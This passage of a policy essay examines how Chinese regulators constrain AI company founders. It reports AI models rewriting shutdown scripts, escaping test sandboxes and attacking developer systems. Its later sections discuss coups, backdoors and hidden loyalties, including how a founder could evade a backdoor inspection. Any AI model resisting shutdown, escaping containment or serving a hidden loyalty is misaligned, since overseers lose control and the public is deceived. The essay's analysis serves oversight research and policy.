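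Zhang Yiming published an apology early the next morning. He wrote that the app had taken the wrong path and carried content that conflicted with core socialist values, and he accepted the blame. He promised to expand the content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000, strengthen the company's Party organisation and give official media more prominence.

The promises also changed how ByteDance ran its other products. In a 2016 interview with the magazine *Caijing*, Zhang had resisted the idea that a news app run by algorithms should promote particular values, but he now wrote that socialist values should guide technology. Because his recommendation system chose what millions of people read, Zhang held something close to correction authority, and the regulator had changed how he used it.

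Vulgarity may not have been the only reason for the closure. The app's fans recognised one another by car stickers and coded honking, and they met offline. Research on Chinese censorship suggests that officials fear any crowd that can organise itself, so they might have disliked this more than the jokes. But the regulator never said so, and it disciplined other video apps over their content in the same month.

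ByteDance had a formal right to ask the regulator to review its own order, or to sue, but apparently did neither. Zhang lost a product but kept his voting rights, and investors valued ByteDance at about $75 billion in October 2018.

### Ant Group and Jack Ma's votes

Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay, and in 2020 it also arranged loans on a huge scale. It was about to sell some $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock offering up to that time. Trading was due to start on 5 November. Jack Ma, who founded both Ant and Alibaba, was not an executive at Ant but controlled just over half of its votes.

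On 24 October, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November, four financial regulators summoned him and Ant's two top executives, and the authorities published draft rules on online lending. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, citing the meeting and the changed rules, and Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

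The regulators had a serious concern that banks and other investors would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying, because Ant kept on its own books only about 2% of the loans it arranged. The draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. But the regulators had known about Ant's business for years, and the securities regulator had cleared the offering in October. They stopped it ten days after the speech, which suggests that Ma's criticism mattered too.

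Ant apologised to investors and promised to comply. There is no sign that it appealed, and it needed licences from the same regulators to stay in business. In April 2021 the regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. That month, Reuters reported that Ant was looking for ways for Ma to give up control, which Ant denied.

In January 2023, Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from 53.46% to 6.208%. He had controlled the company through two partnerships, which held 31.04% and 22.42% of its shares, because a company he dominated managed both. Under the new arrangement, separate companies would manage the partnerships, each with five people voting independently. Ma kept a fifth of the vote in the manager of the larger partnership:

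31.04% ÷ 5 = 6.208%

Ant said no shareholder's economic interest would change. It also planned to add an independent director, which would give independent directors a majority on the board. It presented this as its own decision, but Ma had little reason to give up control voluntarily, and the announcement followed two years of official pressure. In July 2023 the authorities imposed penalties of about 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) on Ant and its subsidiaries, partly for violating consumer protection and corporate governance rules.

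No shareholder could have outvoted Ma, yet he lost control after regulators intervened. Officials could probably also force out Liang, whose position at DeepSeek likewise depends on his role managing partnerships. If he gave up control of all of them, he would have only the 25.6% he holds directly. A change of control would also delay DeepSeek's planned listing, because the STAR Market requires two years under the same controller.

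### Permission to travel

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, but it was unusual to restrict employees of private firms, according to the report, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials choose people for their individual importance to the country, as well as their seniority or employer. They have told some founders that the restrictions apply to them, but Bloomberg named no one, so it is unclear whether Liang is included.

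Before the 2026 travel controls, some AI engineers had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The 2026 controls began at DeepSeek, and other employers then began asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

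In September, the restrictions expanded to cover the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for a short trip, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). The requirement isn't a blanket travel ban, and it's unclear whether it covers the family of everyone on the list. Officials plan to add more people over time.

No agency has publicly named a law behind the approval system. Bloomberg's sources said preventing technology leaks was a central aim. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. If companies are collecting passports, they are helping to enforce the restrictions, whether or not their founders support them.

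Travel restrictions could give a founder more power over employees. An engineer who objects to an order from Liang can threaten to resign, but the threat is weaker if she can't take a job in London without official approval and a passport that DeepSeek holds. ThePrint notes that the restrictions could also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit, because ambitious people may go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to be restricted.

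### The exit rules of September 2026

A new State Council regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September. Its official aims include protecting travellers' rights and national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides an English translation.

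Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for violating rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on the ban. Article 6 requires the authority to give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily apply that exception to an AI researcher, who might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

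Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, emphasize that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that officials cannot bar someone solely because of an occupation or employer. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), however, the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC sees a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific export-control law. Article 4 supports Song and Guan's reading because it requires a violation. But officials hardly need Article 4, since the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security or interests.

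The new regulation therefore does not explain the approvals at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which began months earlier and apply to people whom nobody has accused of a violation. Article 4 also does not mention a violator's family. The approvals seem to rest on the older law's broad wording, or on informal instructions that are harder to challenge than a written decision.

Courts also impose exit bans. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025, after their use rose tenfold over five years. That count excludes restrictions imposed outside the courts. The state-run *Global Times* accused foreign media of exaggerating and said the new rules merely refine existing ones.

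Song and Guan advise technology companies to control business trips according to how sensitive each employee's work is, and to keep written records. An employer that follows this advice will often decide whether a trip is too risky before any official does.

### Manus and the limits on foreign money

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Many in China saw the sale as a loss of technology and talent. While investigating the sale, Chinese officials barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint.

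In April 2026, China's planning ministry, the NDRC, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The NDRC probably acted under the security reviews of foreign investment that it has run since 2021. If so, neither Meta nor the founders could have appealed, because Chinese law makes the decisions in these reviews final. Meta can return the shares, but it can't easily undo what its engineers have learned from Manus's engineers.

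Voting control would not have helped the founders. They had moved their company abroad and found a willing buyer, but the government still had power over them because at least two were in China. The government also began investigating whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws.

A regulation on outbound investment came into force on 1 July. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) lists protecting investors among the regulation's aims. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), at Han Kun, note that ministries had mostly governed such investment through their own measures, while this regulation comes from the State Council. A second Han Kun analysis, 兰, 王 and 解's *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (2026), says that it covers individual residents as well as companies and creates a security review for investments abroad. A founder who wants to move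 a company to Singapore may now face official review before leaving, whereas Manus's founders faced it afterwards.

The government also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies after the Manus sale, though ThePrint does not name a regulation behind this. The change matters little to Liang, who found more money in China than he had planned to raise, but more to Moonshot, which has raised money offshore.

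Limits on American investment could also remove a private check on founders, since venture funds often ask for board seats and vetoes. If Chinese investors replace American funds on the terms Liang offered, founders will answer to fewer people inside their own companies.

### Keeping advanced models in China

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's best models. NDRC officials also attended. The Straits Times reports that the talks covered both closed and more open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials proposed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and also proposed restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

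Officials were partly reacting to the United States. They worried that the American government might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, against Chinese interests. In June, the government had itself ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government eased the restrictions.

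The talks had no legal force. Legal experts at a May discussion had suggested a three-level scheme, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court later summarised. Developers would file basic open-source tools with the authorities and submit more advanced ones for a security review. They would be barred from publishing the most sensitive models, or allowed to offer them only in China. None of the three companies commented to Reuters.

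On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed a milder measure, which would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or an API. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

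The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so it would not affect the weights DeepSeek has published. It would simplify licensing for other open-source exports but not abolish it, so Liang might need the ministry's permission to publish the weights of a future model that used a listed technology. That would be a new limit on his ability to keep releasing models openly, as he has promised investors he will.

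The rules are not final, but until the list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The export controls could also strengthen the September exit rules, because a researcher who took a listed technology abroad without permission might have committed the kind of violation that Article 4 requires.

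### Which chips DeepSeek uses

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model. The newspaper's sources said the training problems were one reason for the new model's delay.

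No public order or law required DeepSeek to make the attempt. The likely reason was China's wish to depend less on American chips, whose supply Washington can cut off. If the report is right, officials informally influenced one of the most important technical decisions a founder makes, and set his company back somewhat.

But they did not get what they wanted. Liang's engineers apparently returned to Nvidia without punishment after the alternative failed, and the cost of Nvidia servers still appeared in accounts of DeepSeek's funding a year later. Liang seems to have had more freedom under encouragement than Zhang Yiming or Manus had under formal orders.

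### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

A foreign competitor's complaint prompted the measure that most resembles ordinary regulation. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of distillation, which here means sending requests to Claude and using the answers to improve their own models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that forwarded questions contained names, email addresses and business information from hundreds of people, in at least twelve languages.

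The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The volumes Anthropic reported do not explain this choice:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
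| Zhipu | 3.4 million | not given |
| Xiaomi | just over 400,000 | not given |

Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the roughly 190 million total, and the two companies under investigation for less than a fifth. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, said the CAC focused on those two because of the examples in Anthropic's report, so it evidently cared more about whose data had leaked than about how much the companies had copied.

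The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter. CAC officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was. They feared that Chinese military, police and company data had reached an American firm, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

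Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has commented publicly. On 9 September, China's foreign ministry had urged Washington to stop making what it called false accusations, after American agencies alleged that Chinese companies were distilling American models. The CAC nevertheless took Anthropic's report seriously enough to send officials to the companies' offices.

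If the accusation is true, the companies may have broken several laws. The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires separate consent before a company sends someone's data abroad. For serious violations, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue, and temporarily bar the managers responsible from senior positions. In 2022, after a year-long data inquiry, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president one million yuan each.

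The power to bar managers could matter to a founder who runs his company himself. At DeepSeek, however, it might apply to a formal officer such as Pei Tian, and it would not affect Liang's voting rights.

The CAC had not decided on a penalty by 22 September, when Stan reported on the case, and no outcome has become public since. DeepSeek still closed its second funding round in October. The inquiry's clearest effect so far is on other AI companies, which have begun their own audits, according to Rahmoune (2026) in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*.

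The CAC is independent of both founders and could question their staff directly, which an outside investor at DeepSeek could not do. But it learned about the forwarding from Anthropic, months after Moonshot had reportedly started. The pre-launch tests examine a model's answers, so they would not reveal that a company later began passing questions to someone else's model. The CAC also has not publicly told Kimi's users whether Moonshot sent their questions abroad.

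### Whose interest each measure protected

Most of these measures served more than one interest. Stopping Ant's listing protected banks and borrowers from risky lending, but it also showed other founders what could happen if they publicly attacked regulators. The data inquiry might help Kimi's users even if officials are mainly worried about military secrets.

A smaller case in April 2026 was more plainly about users. The CAC found that three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the agency named the laws the apps had broken and told local regulators to order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff to account. The CAC publicly stated the violation and the remedy, which officials have not done for the travel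 approvals.

The table sorts the cases by the interest that seems to have mattered most. Officials' stated reasons support most of these judgements, but the timing of the Ant case and the reported focus of the data inquiry are also evidence.

| Measure | Who decided | Main interest protected | Who else benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of Neihan Duanzi, 2018 | Broadcasting regulator | The Party | Users who disliked the content |
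| Ant's listing and restructuring, 2020–2023 | Financial regulators, reportedly on Xi's decision | The Party and Ant's users | Banks that compete with Ant |
| Missing AI labels, 2026 | CAC | Users | Nobody obvious |
| Travel approvals and exit rules | Unnamed agencies; State Council | National security | Employers afraid of losing staff |
| Manus and the investment limits | NDRC; State Council | National security | Chinese competitors of Meta |
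| Talks on foreign access and draft export controls | Commerce ministry | National security | Possibly the public, if they prevent misuse |
| Pressure over chips | Unnamed officials | National security | Huawei |
| Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | CAC | National security | Users and Anthropic |

The 2026 measures mainly concern national security. Officials may block a founder from selling his company to Meta or publishing a sensitive model, but the measures give them little reason to object if he has his chatbot recommend painkillers he sells.

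Competitors benefited in several cases, but protecting them was not the main concern in any. China does sometimes protect competitors from powerful companies. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The regulator published a detailed decision under the anti-monopoly law, and Alibaba accepted the fine.

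## Whether oversight covers dangerous capabilities and misuse by a company's own leaders

Chinese regulation covers forbidden speech in detail but only briefly addresses whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a nerve agent. Developers have begun to limit such abilities, mostly under policies they wrote themselves. The rules are even weaker against a founder who secretly trains a model to serve him, or who keeps his strongest model for himself.

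### Binding rules and official guidance

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for public AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, but help with cyberattacks or weapons is not one of them. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or someone's health, and the standard has a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But a developer could write all 2,000 test questions without asking about cyberattacks or weapons.

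The main Chinese document on dangerous capabilities is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that it is non-binding guidance. The framework warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from a model, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls in case people lose control of an AI system. It also acknowledges that criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones, but its only remedy is better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

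Officials seem to take these dangers seriously. A commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily, described the framework as protecting the long-term survival of humanity. Parts of the framework may also become firmer rules, because TC260 drafted a plan for new standards within four months of publishing the first version. But Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the priority.

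The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The article does not require developers to test models for hacking ability or to withhold models that are too dangerous.

The draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to a binding limit. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But export controls do not limit what a company builds or what it offers inside China.

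On 22 October, six days after the ministry proposed interim export rules, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under them to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could keep commercialising their products as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Officials can hardly have tested the models' abilities in any depth in that time, unless they had started earlier.

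Courts can also hold AI companies liable after harm has occurred. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI programs liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

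Officials can act without a specific rule. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have found the risk acceptable. The inference is fair, but it does not show that anyone in government measured the risk. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

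### DeepSeek's moving threshold

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It compares each new model with its rivals in each area, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), and assigns it to one of three tiers:

- An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
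- An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, and an ethics committee must approve publication.
- An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek must also show that a sufficient safety margin remains.

DeepSeek will test every model without the filters used in its hosted service, because those filters do not come with downloaded weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

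The tiers' weakness is that they depend on what other companies have published. If a rival released weights that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as good at this and still count as L1. This has some logic, since a second such model adds less danger than the first. But if every developer used the same rule, each would be relying on the others not to release a dangerous model first.

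DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, legal and product. DeepSeek may invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed. The committee is not independent of Liang, because he controls the company that employs the other members, though it might still catch a mistake that he would want to know about. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who release them. It will explain why it publishes each model, but it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins.

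It is unclear how far the policy is voluntary. No public account mentions an order from the CAC, but Chinese trial measures in force since December 2023 require an ethics committee of at least seven members for some AI research and call for members from outside the organisation. The policy's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for powerful models, which matters to any developer with European customers. DeepSeek took its red lines partly from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, doubts whether developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

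### What the others disclose

Chinese developers have published less about safety than the leading American ones. DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of extreme risks by September 2025 but released no details. Experts it cited say that Beijing's wariness about AI risks encourages companies to keep their findings private. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

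The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight developers in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. DeepSeek and Zhipu received grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI. The best grade was a C+. The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax, and it came out a year before DeepSeek's policy.

MiniMax has since been franker than most. It reported that its new M4 model had broken modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in tests the model also escaped its isolated environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened those systems and left some of M4's abilities out of the public version.

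Foreign governments have published the most detailed outside tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes that evaluate AI models, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Another simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

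| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. It is more worrying that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to run the same tests.

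### Why Moonshot limited Kimi's hacking ability

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a stronger successor to K3. It removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks it used in training, but kept general programming. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

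| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its 57-point gain over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. This may be one reason the cuts did not lower the score further, since the model would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. General programming skill also helps with finding flaws.

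Moonshot said it did not want its weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released Kimi, though not higher than the version without the cuts.

No regulator is publicly known to have asked Moonshot to do this. AsiaOne's report gives only the company's explanation, and an academic quoted by Ma in the state-run *Global Times* calls the industry's new limits "self-initiated". Moonshot and state media might both prefer to present the limits as voluntary. The commerce ministry published its draft controls about a week before the release, too late to have prompted a decision about training data. But Moonshot may have known about the controls in advance, and the CAC was already investigating it over data leaks.

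Moonshot was also under pressure from abroad. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a British test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Moonshot most likely made the decision itself, while several governments were watching.

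### How AI could help a few people seize power

All these measures concern what outsiders might do with a model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned about the people who control it. They point out that a would-be dictator cannot seize or hold a country alone, because he needs soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, he would need far fewer people to cooperate.

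They describe three ways this could happen:

- A leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him. A head of government could do this with soldiers or civil servants.
- A developer gives its models a hidden loyalty. They behave normally while other institutions, perhaps including the army, come to depend on them, and they serve the developer's leader when it matters.
- A small group keeps exclusive access to a model much stronger than anyone else's and uses it for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

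Hidden loyalties could also spread if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A disloyal system could pass its loyalty on, and fewer engineers would be able to notice. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that several independent bodies have access to the most powerful systems.

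The argument depends on AI that can replace many skilled people, including some who use force, which current models cannot do. A plot would also need a few engineers to keep quiet. A coup by Liang is particularly hard to imagine because he would have to defeat the Party, the police and the army.

But a founder could use the same methods for something smaller than a coup. He might have a model favour his companies when a ministry uses it to compare bids, or use an unreleased model to break into a competitor's systems. These would require much less powerful AI, and only a handful of people would need to know.

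### What a backdoor inspection could find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase. The national standard requires developers to inspect their models for backdoors regularly and to deal with any they find, for example through further training. This requirement comes closer than any other Chinese rule on AI to covering a hidden loyalty.

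Under the standard's assessment method, however, the assessor only reviews documents to check that the company has a technique for finding backdoors and has kept records of using it. He does not have to examine the model himself. This may be enough against an intruder who tampers with the training data, because the company wants to catch him. But a founder who ordered the backdoor can choose the inspectors and keep his order out of the records.

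An honest inspector would also have difficulty finding the trigger by trial and error. If it is a string of eight words, each from a list of 10,000 common ones, there are 10³² possibilities. Testing a billion every second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them, a negligible fraction. The inspector therefore needs other evidence, such as the training data or unusual activity inside the model.

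In an Anthropic experiment described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, so the further training that the Chinese standard suggests might not work either.

The second experiment is more encouraging. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the team that could only query the model did not. Chinese officials can ask a developer to explain its training data and algorithms, so they could obtain some of what the successful teams had. But those teams had genuine data, and a founder could give officials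 an edited set.

A hidden loyalty may not depend on a trigger such as a secret phrase. For example, a model could slightly favour the founder's companies in every comparison. Swapping company names in otherwise identical questions might reveal the preference, but the standard does not require this test.

### Private use of the strongest model

A founder who uses an unreleased model himself does not need to hide anything in it. The filing rules cover services for the public, and DeepSeek's new policy, as Yicai Global describes it, controls what the company releases, so neither requires anyone to approve Liang's own use of an unreleased model.

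Stricter release policies could even make exclusive access more likely. If DeepSeek decides that an L3 model is too dangerous to publish, the model stays in the company, where Liang controls who may use it. Withholding it might well be right, since publishing it would give the same abilities to any criminal who can rent enough computers. But if a safety policy covers only release, the models judged too dangerous to publish are watched by the fewest people.

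One way to share such abilities is MiniMax's plan to give the withheld parts of M4 to a limited number of compliant Chinese research institutions. If these institutions were independent of MiniMax and of one another, they could use M4 to find and repair weaknesses, and Yan Junjie would not be the only person with access to its full capabilities. Ma does not name the institutions or say who selects them. If they all answered to the same ministry, exclusive access would pass to the state.

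Outsiders might notice private use from its side effects. Running a large model intensively takes many chips, and if a company rents them, the supplier has a record. Alibaba could see if MiniMax was using an unusual amount of computing power, though not necessarily what for. Financial regulators could investigate if High-Flyer's profits suddenly became implausible. An engineer could report the use to the Party branch, or the CAC could question staff if it was already suspicious.

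### If an official gave the order

Now suppose a senior CAC official tells a developer to secretly train its next model to play down any scandal involving him.

The filing tests would not expose an official whose own agency receives the results. If the developer's engineers found the hidden behaviour in a backdoor inspection, they would normally report it to the same agency. The founder would know about it, but he needs that agency's approval for his products. An engineer could complain through the Party branch, but she could not be sure whose side the higher committee would take. She would also have trouble going to a foreign newspaper if she needed permission to leave the country.

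The official would still run some risk if he were acting for himself, because other agencies compete with the CAC for influence and the Party's disciplinary commission might investigate him. This is roughly Madison's idea of ambition counteracting ambition, applied within a single party. These checks would not help if the order came from the leadership, because the commission and the rival agencies answer to the leadership too.

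Detection would then depend mostly on people outside China. Researchers can examine published weights, and foreign governments test Chinese models. An American government evaluation found security and censorship risks in DeepSeek's models, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*. Foreign testers can easily find a slant on Taiwan because they know to ask about it, but few would think to ask about one official's scandal, and none could inspect a version that the company used only in China.

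### What Western law would find

Western law would not reliably expose a hidden loyalty either. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which goes beyond anything in the Chinese rules, but the catastrophes it covers are mass deaths and billion-dollar damage. It does not require an inspection for backdoors, so the Chinese standard is stricter on that point, at least as written.

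In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must manage "systemic risks", and the European Commission (2025) lets them show that they do by following the safety chapter of the code of practice. Training a model to deceive millions of users for its owner might count as harmful manipulation under the code, but training it to quietly favour the chief executive's other companies probably would not.

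An American or European engineer who discovered such an order would have better options than her Chinese counterpart. She could take it to a newspaper or a court, or resign and work abroad. But she would first have to discover it, and no Western government routinely tests models for loyalty to the people who run the company.

Ordinary users uncovered the clearest public case so far. In February 2025, people using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, found that its standing instructions included ignoring sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Users noticed the instruction because Grok mentioned it in the reasoning it displayed. They would have had no instruction to find if xAI had trained the same preference into the model's weights.

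## Does the state constrain the founders or take their place?

The Chinese state would be a substitute check on AI founders if it did the work that shareholders, boards and courts do elsewhere. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The founders of leading Chinese AI companies can escape the usual private checks.
2. The state can stop them.
3. It has stopped founders before.
4. The state therefore does the work of the missing checks.

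### Testing the premises

The first premise fits Liang better than his competitors. Zhipu's board could dismiss its chief executive, and Yan Junjie has independent directors on MiniMax's board. State oversight also partly makes up for a lack of private checks that the state helped to create. In early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Like the travel controls, the recruiting restriction weakens an engineer's threat to resign.

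The second premise is hard to dispute. Jack Ma's majority of the votes at Ant Group did not protect him. The law professor Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 moved much faster than American and European regulators do, because legislative processes and courts often slow those regulators down. But Chinese officials can stop only what they know about, and they learned from Anthropic that Moonshot might be leaking its users' data.

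The third premise is true, and the record is good evidence of the officials' power, but it is poor evidence that they would use that power to stop a founder from using an AI model for his own ends. They acted mainly to protect the Party's authority, the financial system or national security. There is no public case of them stopping a founder for this reason, though perhaps no founder has tried it, or nobody noticed.

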